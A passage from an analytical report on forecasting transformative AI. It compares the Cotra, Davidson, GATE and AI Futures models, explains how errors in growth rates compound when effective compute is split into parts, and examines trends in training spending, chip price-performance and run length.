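| Grows at a set rate or along a set path | Spending, chip price-performance, algorithmic efficiency | Spending, at one rate before investors wake up and another after | Human workforce | The company's compute and research staff |
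| Calculated inside the model | The date when affordable compute reaches the requirement | Chip price-performance, algorithmic efficiency, share of tasks automated, date of the wake-up | The same apart from the wake-up, plus investment, the use of compute and world output | Algorithmic efficiency, time horizon, automation of coding, research taste |
| Fixed relationships | The compute requirement | Compute needed for each share of tasks, returns to research, substitution between tasks | The same, plus the cost of rapid expansion and the planner's aims | Time horizon at each level of effective compute, horizon needed for an automated coder, returns to research |
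| Mostly measured | Past chip prices | Returns to chip research, from 2006–2022 data | Chip prices and speeds, chip failure rates, factory construction times | Recent time horizons |
| Mostly guessed | The compute requirement | The requirement, the gap between 20% and all tasks, the wake-up point | The requirement, the same gap, the limit on algorithmic efficiency | The horizon needed, how its growth accelerates |

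Cotra relies most on constant growth rates, the first of the four kinds of constancy. Davidson replaces two of her growth rates with relationships between research and results. His wake-up is a rule of choice, because investors always respond to the same signal in the same way. GATE uses a more demanding rule, under which its planner always follows the best plan. The AI Futures Model depends mainly on the relationship between effective compute and time horizon, although its paths for compute and staff also include assumptions about what companies will choose.

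All four models also fix the set of inputs. None has a separate term for training data, for example, and the AI Futures Project in effect assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. The first three rank every task or system by effective compute alone. *GATE* lists this among its limitations, for much the same reason Yudkowsky gave. It also cites research suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. A single measure of effective compute cannot represent such a limit.

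More detail has not always meant better evidence. Epoch AI took the wear on chips from a study of 18,688 processors in one supercomputer and the time needed to build a chip factory from 635 construction projects, but it took the compute requirement from Cotra. Davidson's requirement is close to hers, so three of the models depend on much the same guess. Epoch AI also calls its limit on algorithmic efficiency highly speculative. Its paper gives the default limit as 10,000 times the 2025 level in one place and 100,000 times in another, with a range from 50 to 100 million.

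### The case for detail

The AI Futures Project argues for a detailed model partly because the inputs to AI progress will not all keep growing at past rates. Chip production, energy, investment and the supply of researchers could each run short. It also argues that AI may speed up its own development. These effects push in opposite directions, and a forecaster who only extends the time-horizon trend cannot weigh them against each other.

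Both modelling teams let visitors to their websites change the numbers in their models. Epoch AI hopes that stating its assumptions will make the debate more transparent. The AI Futures Project says that a model helps people see which disagreements matter most. It concedes that only some of its parameter values rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

It uses the rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it already has, and says it would never confidently extend its main trend for thirty years. METR's series starts with a model from 2019, so at the end of 2025 the rule allowed an extension to about 2032, which is roughly Lifland's median. The simulations run into the 2050s and beyond, but the forecasters warn that reality is increasingly likely to diverge from the model over such long periods.

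Disputing a model's numbers one at a time can mislead readers when the numbers depend on each other. Davidson concluded from his model that, for a given compute requirement, a slower takeoff means earlier human-level AI. If there is a wider gap between the compute needed for AI to do 20% of tasks and the compute needed for all of them, AI can do the easier tasks sooner, which brings in investment and speeds up research. A critic replied that whatever slows the takeoff might also make AI a poorer substitute for human researchers. When the critic widened the gap, lowered the substitution exponent from −0.5 to −1.25 and removed the option of trading training compute against running costs, the slower takeoff came with later human-level AI. Davidson's conclusion therefore assumes that the causes of a slow takeoff do not also delay AI in other ways.

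### What reviewers found

The same critic read Davidson's code and found an assumption about the easiest tasks. Users set the compute needed for all tasks and the gap between that and 20%. The program then fills in the other levels by dividing the gap, in orders of magnitude, into seven equal steps. It places 50% of tasks four steps below the top, 20% seven steps below, 10% eight and a half and 5% nine and a half. Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than Davidson thought, and leaves the figure for 20% unchanged:

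| Share of tasks | FLOP needed, Davidson's settings | FLOP needed, harder final tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.7 × 10³⁰ | 3.2 × 10²⁹ |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ | 3.2 × 10³⁰ |
| 20% | 10³² | 10³² |
| 50% | 5.2 × 10³³ | 10³⁵ |
| 100% | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ |

Making the hardest tasks harder also made the easiest 5% almost twelve times easier, so investors in the model started to increase their spending about two and a half years earlier. After the critic rewrote the code to keep the difficulty of the early levels fixed, the takeoff with the harder final tasks lasted 11 years instead of about 8.6.

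Davidson's argument, which the critic acknowledged, is that if tasks are close together above 20%, they are probably close together below it too. That seems a fair default, but it doesn't suit every reason for changing the estimate. For example, learning that robotics is harder than expected is no reason to think that AI will master simple office work sooner.

Davidson and Epoch AI both assume a fixed list of tasks, which is a problem if new kinds of work appear. Davidson suggested that users who expect new tasks could raise the compute requirement to cover them and lower the substitution exponent. But the requirement would then depend on which jobs exist when AI arrives, which is partly what the model is meant to predict. The critic compared this to the Lucas critique, because the equations would have to stay valid while the meaning of their quantities changed.

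The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, asked for more discussion of how leaving out new tasks affects its main conclusions. He was more concerned that the substitution exponent stays constant for the whole period. AI may at first make experienced staff more valuable by handling routine work, and later supervise or replace them. Golub suspected that many of the model's conclusions would not hold if the exponent changed over time. *GATE* acknowledges both limitations. It says that new tasks would complicate the computation and that including every bottleneck would be impractical, but that later versions may add some. Golub did not want a changing exponent in this version, and he recommended the paper for publication.

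Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, was less satisfied with GATE. In a review that Epoch AI published as *Comments from Ryan*, he said the model in effect ignores AI that is faster or better than people, which he considered a fatal flaw. He could not tell whether many of its details, such as the compute used to run models, made any difference, and he suspected that no choice of parameters would reproduce his own view. He had spent only about three hours on the review and had trouble with the website, so he may have missed some options. But he noticed that GATE does not separate the compute used for research experiments from the rest, a distinction that turned out to matter in the AI Futures Model.

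### How the AI Futures dates moved

The AI Futures Project had published an earlier model with *AI 2027* in April 2025. That model's main milestone was the superhuman coder, a faster and cheaper version of the automated coder. With median settings it gave January 2027 if time horizons grew faster than exponentially, and September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The December model gave December 2031, between three and five years later. AI Futures Project divides the five-year difference as follows:

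| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up of research from AI before it can do all coding | 2 years |
| Compute for experiments added as an input to research | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in the company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Other parameter values revised | 1 year |

The first two rows, which account for three of the five years, reflect changes to the model's structure. The old version assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research, algorithmic efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, with no allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. It also contained a programming error that exaggerated the help from early AI systems. New data accounts for only 0.6 of the year in the last row, because measured time horizons had grown more slowly than the old settings implied. The forecasters say that changes to the model affected their views more than new evidence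 did.

They have kept making corrections. In January 2026 they fixed a problem in the comparison, which made the new model's dates slightly later and its takeoff slightly slower.

The old model's range of dates covered only part of the uncertainty, because the forecasters produced it by running the same equations many times with different parameter values. More runs would not have revealed the missing input or the programming error. Measured from April 2025, the forecast wait for a superhuman coder rose from 21 months to 80, and the new model gives only a 9% chance that one arrives before the old median.

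The forecasters also changed their estimate of what happens after coding is automated. In the old model, if AI does all the research and only its research taste improves, each doubling of research speed takes about 30% less time than the last. In the new model, under the same assumptions, each doubling takes 20% more time than the last at the median settings, so progress from this source alone slows down. Doublings still speed up in 38% of the simulations.

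Because the assumptions were written down, the forecasters could find their mistakes and estimate roughly how much each had affected the forecast. But they found them only after publishing, and the new model may contain others, which could shift the dates in either direction. In April, Lifland had set his own median for the superhuman coder at 2030, more than a year later than that of the model version he was adjusting, because he expected the model to have flaws he didn't know about. He now thinks his later date was closer to the truth. He has made the same kind of adjustment to the new model, partly for unknown errors and partly for possible data shortages. The adjustment adds about a year and a half to his median for the automated coder and moves the date by which he is 90% confident of seeing one from 2062 to 2085.

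## What division does to forecast error

Lifland's extra year and a half is meant to cover mistakes he couldn't identify. Errors in growth rates are easier to handle, because a forecaster can calculate how they build up over the years and across the parts of a model.

### How errors in growth rates combine

Suppose a quantity *Q* is the product of *n* parts, and part *i* grows by *g*ᵢ orders of magnitude a year. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so after *T* years

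log₁₀ *Q*(*T*) = log₁₀ *Q*(0) + *T*(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ)

If the forecaster's figure for each rate is off by *e*ᵢ, the forecast is off by *T*(*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ) orders of magnitude. The error from any one rate therefore grows in proportion to the number of years, and an error of 0.1 has the same effect whichever rate it is in. A mistake about the starting level does not grow, so a forecaster who starts with double the true value and gets everything else right will still be at double the true value in twenty years.

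Nobody knows the errors in advance, but a forecaster may know their typical size. If each rate has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors in any two rates have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the forecast is

*T*σ√(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)ρ)

For example, four rates might each be uncertain by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of about 1.26. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the square root is 2, so the uncertainty over 20 years is 20 × 0.1 × 2 = 4 orders of magnitude. If all four errors move together, ρ is 1 and the square root is 4, so the uncertainty is 8 orders of magnitude.

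| Years | One rate | Four rates, independent errors | Four rates, correlation of 0.5 | Four rates, errors moving together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 | 6.3 | 8 |

The correlation between the errors is often harder to estimate than the rates. A surge in AI investment could pay for more chips, longer training runs and more researchers at once, and a forecaster who did not expect it would underestimate all three. Errors can also offset each other, and in this example a correlation of −⅓ would cancel them completely.

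Splitting a quantity does not by itself add error. If a forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithm of each part over the same years, the slopes add up to the slope for the total, so forecasting the parts gives the same result as forecasting the total. The forecasts differ only if the forecaster treats the parts differently, for example by taking their growth rates from separate studies or by expecting one of them to slow down. That freedom is the main reason to split the total, but it also means the errors in the parts no longer have to add up to the error in the total.

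Errors build up less when the guesses being multiplied all describe a single moment. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to Scott Alexander's 2026 post, compares such guesses to a random walk in logarithms, in which each wrong factor is a step up or down and the steps partly cancel. Five factors that are each wrong by about a factor of two typically give an answer that is wrong by a factor of a little under five. As an example, the reply estimates the number of car dealerships in the United States from the population, how often people buy a car, how long a sale takes, how many salespeople a dealership has and how many hours they work. The result is 6,000, and the true number is about 60,000. At least two of the guesses were probably wrong in the same direction, since a sale seems to take longer than assumed and a dealership to have fewer salespeople.

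The same post warns that the method fails if even one factor is badly wrong. In a long projection, an error of only 0.1 orders of magnitude a year in one factor is enough, because it grows to a hundredfold error after 20 years.

### When forecasting the parts helps

Economists have studied whether it is better to forecast a total directly or to forecast its parts and add them up. Most of this work concerns sums, such as a price index that covers many kinds of goods, but the reasoning also applies to AI because the logarithm of effective compute is a sum.

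Yehuda Grunfeld and Zvi Griliches argued in 1960 that more detail does not necessarily improve a forecast. A detailed model needs an equation for every part, and each equation will be somewhat wrong. If the equations for individual firms' investment all leave out the same influence, their errors add up in the total, while disturbances that affect only one firm tend to cancel. A single equation for the total can therefore be more accurate than the sum of many poor equations, although good equations for the parts would be more accurate still.

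Hubrich and Hendry (2005), in *Forecasting Aggregates by Disaggregates*, compared three methods:

- forecast the total from its own past
- forecast each part and add up the results
- forecast the total directly, but use the past of the parts as additional evidence

In theory, the last method should be the most accurate if the forecaster knows the process that generates the data. Real forecasters have to choose a model and estimate it from a limited sample, and each added part brings more coefficients to estimate. Hendry and Hubrich found that data on the components of inflation in the euro area and the United States improved forecasts of the total in some situations but not in others. In a 2011 ECB working paper, Colin Bermingham noted that economists generally accept that the choice of method is an empirical matter, and that results in the literature often go unexplained.

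None of the four models of AI progress in the previous section uses the last method. A forecaster could apply it by extending the trend in effective compute and using other data, such as chip orders or hiring, only to judge whether that trend is about to change.

Hendry and Hubrich (2011), in *Combining Disaggregate Forecasts or Combining Disaggregate Information to Forecast an Aggregate*, also worked out what happens if a relationship shifts just as the forecast begins. The shift changes how accurate each method is, but not how the methods compare. The differences between methods come from badly specified equations and imprecise estimates, which forecasters can reduce by using fewer variables. If the same holds for AI, occasional breaks in trends are a weak reason to add or avoid detail. Separate evidence that one part is about to change, as with the limit on training time, is a better reason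 to divide the total.

### Cancelling errors in American energy forecasts

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has published projections of the country's energy use almost every year since 1982, so both the totals and the parts can be compared with actual use. According to EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review*, the projections assume known technology and current laws, so some errors come from later policy changes that the agency did not try to predict.

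Winebrake and Sakva (2006) examined the forecasts sector by sector in *An Evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts*. Five-year forecasts made between 1982 and 1998 overestimated industrial energy use by an average of 5.9% and underestimated transport energy use by 4.5%. The average error in total energy use was only 0.1%.

That last figure understates the typical error, because forecasts that were too high in some years offset forecasts that were too low in others. In *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption*, O'Neill and Desai (2003) also averaged the errors without regard to direction, and found a typical error in total consumption of about 2% for horizons of up to nine years and 3–4% for horizons of 10 to 13 years. The errors in the total did not cancel completely. RFF's *Understanding Errors in EIA Projections of Energy Demand* reports a fairly persistent tendency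 to underestimate total demand over 22 years of forecasts.

O'Neill and Desai also divided energy use into two factors, gross domestic product (GDP) and energy intensity, which is the energy used per dollar of GDP. For horizons of ten years or more, GDP projections were more than 15% too high and intensity projections were more than 15% too low. If GDP is 15% too high and intensity 15% too low, their product is only about 2% too low (1.15 × 0.85 = 0.98). If the EIA then corrected only its GDP forecast, its forecast of energy use would be 15% too low. O'Neill and Desai warn that improving only one of the two forecasts could make the forecasts of energy use worse.

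Some of this cancellation was arithmetic. Estimates of GDP in the starting year were too low, which made estimates of intensity (energy use divided by GDP) too high by about the same proportion. But this cannot explain the long-run errors, where projected GDP was too high and projected intensity too low. O'Neill and Desai suggest that the models may have underestimated how much energy use rises with income, overestimated future energy prices, or expected efficiency to improve too quickly.

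An input can also be badly wrong without affecting the total much. Projections made in 1980 for the oil price in 1990 were wrong by a factor of two to three, but the accompanying projections of oil consumption were wrong by only about 2%. O'Neill and Desai, who report these figures from earlier research, attribute the difference to demand responding only weakly to price. By contrast, effective compute is a simple product, so an error of a factor of two in any part causes an error of a factor of two in the total.

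For its 1994 projections, the EIA replaced its model with a more detailed one that represented many individual technologies and added more sources of supply. O'Neill and Desai found no substantial change in accuracy at horizons of three, five or seven years, and Winebrake and Sakva found no improvement within the sectors over two decades. The extra detail does not seem to have made the forecasts more accurate, but the new model was not necessarily a failure, since the agency wanted it partly to analyse new policies.

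The period was also unusually calm. O'Neill and Desai's analysis starts in 1982 and so leaves out the oil crises of the 1970s. In earlier research they cite, every projection made before 1980 of American energy use in 2000 was too high. The cancellation after 1982 is therefore weak evidence that errors will offset each other when an industry is changing quickly.

### How Cotra's and Davidson's inputs turned out

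The errors in early models of AI progress were mostly in the same direction. In 2025, John Crox compared the inputs to Davidson's model with newer data from Epoch AI. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander applied most of Crox's conclusions to Cotra's report as well. He concluded that both forecasters were close on spending and operations per dollar, but that they ignored the growing length of training runs and expected algorithmic efficiency to rise by about 30% a year when it was tripling.

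On Alexander's figures, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Dividing the expected growth by 1.3, to remove the 30% a year expected from algorithmic progress, leaves growth in training compute of about 2.8-fold a year. Training compute in the data grew 3.6-fold a year, higher by a factor of 1.3, which longer training runs would roughly account for.

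| Growth per year | Expected, according to Alexander | Measured, according to Alexander | Expected, according to Crox | Measured, according to Crox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8× | 3.6× | 2× | 4× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3× | 1.25× | 3× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× | 2.5× | 12× |
| Years to grow by 12 orders of magnitude | 21.6 | 11.7 | 30.2 | 11.1 |

Alexander's round figure for the distance AI had to cover from 2020 is twelve orders of magnitude. Covering it would take 12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6, or 21.6 years, at the expected annual rate and 12 ÷ log₁₀ 10.7, or 11.7 years, at the measured one. After five years, total growth at the two rates differs by a factor of about 230.

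Crox's expected rate is lower because he used the starting settings of Davidson's interactive model. In those settings, world output grows by 3% a year, the share of it spent on chips by 19%, and the share of chips used for training by 55%. Together, these multiply training compute by about 1.9 a year, and slow improvements in chips add a little more. Research on algorithms multiplies this by about 1.25, for a total of roughly 2.5.

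Cotra's longer-run assumptions, that spending doubles every two years and chip prices halve every two and a half, also give about 2.5. But she expected spending to rise much faster before 2025, to $1 billion for the largest training run, which probably explains why Alexander's figure is higher. The faster early rise also helps explain why her median was 2052 and not about 2042, the date that 21.6 years would imply.

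The measured rates also differ because Crox and Alexander calculated growth in training compute differently. Crox used Epoch AI's direct estimate of four- to fivefold growth a year, multiplied it by Epoch AI's tripling of algorithmic efficiency, and rounded the result to 12. Alexander multiplied separate growth rates for spending, prices and training time, and got 3.6 for training compute. Crox had noticed a similar mismatch in Epoch AI's figures. Spending was growing 2.6-fold a year and chips were becoming 1.35 times more cost-effective, which implies 3.5-fold growth in compute, but the direct estimate was 4.6. This discrepancy hardly matters over five years, but over twenty it would grow to a factor of more than 200.

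The measured rate for algorithmic efficiency is even less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the compute needed for a given capability may be falling tenfold a year or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* guesses 20-fold a year for efforts to match what earlier systems could already do, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. If efficiency had risen tenfold a year since 2020 and compute 3.6-fold, twelve orders of magnitude would take less than eight years. Cotra's rate was clearly too low, though the exact size of the error is unknown.

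Even so, critics could make this comparison in 2025 because Cotra and Davidson had published their inputs separately. Critics who had only the date of 2052 would have had little to check for decades.

### Whether a detailed model hinges on one input

Nostalgebraist's complaint about Cotra's reliance on Moore's law was part of a wider criticism that a model can look elaborate and still depend on one or two numbers, some of them rough guesses. He mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside. Alexander thinks the wider criticism was right, and that the remark about algorithmic progress turned out to be the important part.

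The weak point was hard to find because all the growth rates have equal weight in the sum. Starting from total growth of 3.6-fold a year, adding 0.1 orders of magnitude a year to any of them shortens the 21.6 years to 18.3, and subtracting 0.1 lengthens them to 26.3. Algorithmic efficiency mattered more than spending only because Cotra's figure for it was further from the truth. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how wrong each input could be as well as how sensitive the result is to it. Cotra partly did this by writing that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component.

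Alexander claims that correcting this one input would have brought the forecast very close, and on his own figures he is right. Tripling efficiency while keeping Cotra's other inputs gives growth of about 8.3-fold a year, which covers twelve orders of magnitude in 13.1 years, compared with 11.7 years when every input is correct. On Crox's figures, the same correction gives 15.4 years, compared with 11.1. Correcting only training compute gives 17.2 years, so compute mattered nearly as much as efficiency.

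The compute requirement is another candidate. Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox runs it with Epoch AI's numbers. But the new growth rates alone moved the date from 2040 only to late 2034. Crox also reduced the compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, because he judged that AI systems in late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. That change alone moved the date to 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028. Crox's average of about 2030 comes from a range of scenarios, most of which assume that growth will slow. He considered the lower requirement the more debatable change, since nobody has measured what share of research tasks AI can do.

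Alexander gives the requirement less importance. He notes that Cotra averaged several estimates of it, and that keeping only the most plausible one hardly changes the result because the highest and lowest cancel out. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes this with the example of an economist whose growth forecast includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of rich gifts from aliens. The extremes might cancel, but a prime minister would have good reason to distrust the rest of the forecast. The comparison is deliberately unfair to Cotra, but the problem is real, because an average in which extreme estimates cancel doesn't show whether the method that produced them works.

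So nostalgebraist was right about the model, but readers couldn't tell from his criticism which number to fix. He had emphasized Moore's law, but Cotra's projection of chip prices held up fairly well.

### Distributions and changing rates

Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for important inputs, such as the growth of algorithmic efficiency, and he wanted distributions that change over time. He also guessed correctly that efficiency would rise faster than Cotra expected, although he had two more years of data. Alexander reports that Cotra's model assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast, and suggests that distributions might have exposed the weak input.

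As a rough test, suppose the four uncertain rates from the start of this section add up to 3.6-fold growth a year, and each has a standard deviation of 0.1 orders of magnitude a year. The chance of growth as fast as 10.7-fold a year is about 1% if the errors are independent and about 12% if they move together. A model with independent distributions would have looked more careful than Cotra's but still have almost ruled out the growth that occurred. In both cases the central forecast stays at 21.6 years. Distributions can show that a forecast may be far off, but they do not correct a poor central estimate.

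Letting the growth rates change over time also affects the forecast. In Crox's central scenario, growth in training compute slows from fourfold a year to 2.5-fold by the early 2030s, and growth in efficiency slows from threefold to 2.25-fold. Effective compute would then grow less than sixfold a year instead of twelvefold. After a steady eight-year slowdown, effective compute would be about a twentieth of what constant growth would produce. But Crox chose the pace of the slowdown himself, partly to match the data centres that companies had announced. A forecaster who follows Hobbhahn's advice still has to assume how quickly growth rates drift and how closely they move together, and hold those assumptions fixed for the whole period.

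### Whether the other inputs would have stayed the same

Alexander's corrected forecast changes one or two inputs and keeps the rest as Cotra set them. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten doubted that Cotra would have left the rest alone, for much the same reason that Alexander distrusts Davidson's many parameters. The commenter argued that if she had started with a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable again, without meaning to mislead anyone. Yudkowsky argued more harshly that an institution can easily commission a 169-page report from a sincere author whose conclusion doesn't shock the institution.

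Alexander replied that Cotra had little room to adjust this input because she had only one suitable study. The arithmetic mostly supports him. In that study, the compute needed to match an older image-recognition program halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra used a lower figure, but even with the study's figure, twelve orders of magnitude would have taken about 18 years. Her largest error seems to have come mainly from the evidence available in 2020, whatever pressure she may have felt.

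The commenter answered that Cotra had room to adjust other parts of her model. When she moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she listed about five changes to the model, and none was a simple increase in the rate of algorithmic progress. She attributed the changes mostly to further thought and conversation, and less to events. Her dates also moved in the same direction as opinion around her, although she revised them before ChatGPT appeared and opinion shifted most.

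This shows that in 2020 a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date, but not that Cotra chose her inputs to avoid one. The commenter conceded that this suspicion is very hard to disprove. Alexander calculated what the model would have produced with a better input, which doesn't establish what Cotra would have published. A forecaster could make the two easier to compare by choosing and publishing the inputs before calculating the date.

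## Compute: spending, chip prices and training time

Cotra's and Davidson's spending figures held up well for five years. A forecaster can't simply extend them over twenty, because nobody can pay for that much growth and the companies spending the money may change their plans long before it runs out.

### How a run's compute divides

The compute in a training run depends on how much the developer spends, how many operations a dollar buys and how long the run lasts. A cluster of chips costs the same to buy whether it trains a model for one month or six, so a forecaster who starts from the purchase price has to multiply by the length of the run. But many cost estimates cover only the time the run uses the chips. These already rise with the run's length, so multiplying by it again would count it twice. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) measured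 costs this way and found that they had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The latest figure from Epoch AI, updated in November 2026, is 3.5-fold a year.

| Growth per year | Starting from the cost of the run | Starting from the price of the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3.5× | 1.9× |
| Operations per dollar | 1.49× | 1.3× |
| Length of run | Already in the cost | 1.4× |
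| Training compute | 5.2× | 3.5× |

The total in the first column is close to Epoch AI's direct estimate of fivefold annual growth. Multiplying that total by another 1.4 a year to account for longer training runs would make a ten-year projection too high by a factor of 29. The second column uses *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which reports that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months while their hardware costs grew 1.9-fold a year. The second column's total is probably lower because the estimates cover different years and machines.

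Chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, but unevenly. Epoch AI found that it grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A rate measured over eighteen months may therefore mostly reflect when those months fell between two generations of chips. These rates also apply to buying chips, whereas many developers rent them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, so developers renting the same chips got fewer operations per dollar.

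The nine-month limit on training runs depends on two other sub-trends, the rates at which chips and algorithms improve. A developer who starts a run commits to the chips and algorithms available then, while a rival who starts later can use better ones. Suppose a run must finish on a given date and lasts *L* years, and chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *r*. The run's effective compute is proportional to *L* × e^(−*rL*), which is largest when *L* = 1/*r*. If chips improve 1.35-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency improves threefold, *r* = ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 1.40. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate.

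If algorithmic efficiency only doubled every year, the best length for a training run would be about 12 months. A projection with slower efficiency growth but the same nine-month limit is therefore inconsistent. Epoch AI's interval for the limit is 6.1 to 14.2 months, and its interval for when developers will reach it is August 2025 to September 2029.

### One run, one company and the world

A training run uses only part of its developer's compute, which is itself only part of the world's. Epoch AI measures developers' compute and the world's in H100 equivalents. One H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The table is based on the assumption that chips run at 30% of their peak speed all year.

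| | Stock at the end of 2025 | Operations | Recent growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run (Grok 4) | – | 5 × 10²⁶ in the run | 5× |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million H100 equivalents | 1.6 × 10²⁸ a year | 4× |
| World | About 16 million in operation | 1.5 × 10²⁹ a year | 3× |

At these rates, within about 11 years a single training run would need more operations than all the world's AI chips could perform in a year. Each rate is reasonable for the period in which it was measured, but they cannot all continue for twenty years.

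If OpenAI is typical of leading developers, the fivefold rate is the product of three yearly increases: world compute grows threefold, the developer's share of it grows 1.33-fold, and the share of the developer's compute used for its largest run grows 1.25-fold. Growth in the two shares accounts for about a third of the total, measured in orders of magnitude, and neither share can exceed 100%.

The developer's share of the world's AI compute could approach its limit quite soon. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and their compute keeps growing a third faster than the world's, they will have over 80% within five years. After that, fourfold annual growth would require the world's capital spending on AI (chips, buildings and power equipment) to more than double every year, even with better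 chips.

World compute hasn't grown steadily either. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total stock had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge. Its *AI scaling* lists a November 2026 estimate of 2.6-fold growth in compute capacity over a year.

### Two changes of pace since 2010

Until about 2010, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled about every 20 months, roughly as fast as chips improved. The growth rate then rose and stayed higher, a change known as a structural break. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts growth since 2010 at 4.4-fold a year and attributes most of it to higher spending. A forecast that extended the old rate from 2010 would now be too low by a factor of about 25 million.

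In 2018 OpenAI estimated that compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. Epoch AI measures growth of 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Extending OpenAI's rate from the same 2018 starting point would lead to the opposite error, overestimating compute in 2026 by a factor of about 3,400.

Part of the difference comes from the data. OpenAI fitted its line to a small number of very large training runs, from AlexNet, an image-recognition program of 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program of 2017 that was far larger than most systems of its time. With so few points, one extreme result at the end can change the slope considerably. Epoch AI now has a database of more than 3,700 models and usually defines the frontier as the five or ten largest at any time. It reran its analysis with the top five, ten and fifteen models and with different starting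 years, and the growth rate barely changed.

The rate still depends somewhat on which models are counted. It is 4.2-fold for leading models of all types since 2018 and fivefold for language models alone since 2020.

OpenAI had also measured a period when developers could increase compute quickly by using chips that already existed. AlexNet's developers used two graphics chips, so their successors could multiply compute many times over just by using more. Epoch AI estimates that compute worth less than $30 million can be rented with almost no delay, while buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year and building a data centre takes one or two years. A forecaster in 2018 might have guessed that the period of easy growth would end, although the trend on the chart did not show it.

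Growth in the compute used for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, seems to have paused after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributed the pause to a shortage of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance, and predicted that growth would resume. Outsiders can't easily check whether it did. Epoch AI says it has limited data on the closed models released since early 2025, so the claim that compute still grows fivefold a year rests partly on older models.

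### When spending has to slow

If spending on a single training run starts at $1 billion and grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach $100 trillion, roughly the world's yearly output, in 12.6 years. At the present 3.5-fold rate, it would take 9.2 years. The world's total capital spending on AI would reach that level sooner because it starts much higher. Epoch AI expects it to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. At 2.5-fold growth, it would equal world output in five years.

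In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), mostly researchers at Google DeepMind, project past trends forward another decade. They assume that investment grows 2.5-fold a year and, with better chips and methods, get ten billion times more effective compute. For readers who doubt that investment can keep growing, they also give a version in which the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year, or about a millionfold over the decade. The millionfold figure is much easier to believe, but it describes cheaper use of today's abilities and is little help in predicting how large the biggest training runs will be.

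The simplest way to build in a slowdown is to cap spending at a share of economic output. Cotra did this, limiting the largest run to 1% of the output of the largest national economy. Suppose the cap is $1 trillion, about 1% of world output. Starting from a $1 billion run, spending reaches the cap after 7.5 years if it grows 2.5-fold a year and after 5.5 years if it grows 3.5-fold. Once both have reached the cap, the two projections are identical. The measured growth rate therefore no longer affects the twenty-year figure for spending, but raising the cap to 10% multiplies that figure by ten, and the right cap can't be determined from trends in past AI spending.

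A modeller can also choose a date when growth slows. In the next table, the cost of a training run starts at $1 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year until the slowdown, then 3% a year, about as fast as the world economy. Operations per dollar grow 1.5-fold a year throughout.

| Years until the slowdown | Cost of the largest run by then | Growth in training compute after 20 years | Years until compute has grown a millionfold |
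|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $43 billion | 240,000× | 23 |
| 5 | $530 billion | 2.7 million× | 18 |
| 7 | $6.4 trillion | 31 million× | 12 |

Each extra year of fast growth brings the millionfold mark forward by almost three years, because it replaces nearly four years of slow growth. So a forecaster who doesn't know whether spending will slow in 2029 or 2033 will be unsure of the milestone's date by more than a decade, even if they know every other number exactly. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, an extra year of fast growth brings a milestone in effective compute forward by only about 0.8 years. But that assumes researchers can keep improving methods at the same pace with much less new compute for experiments.

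### Power, chips and capital

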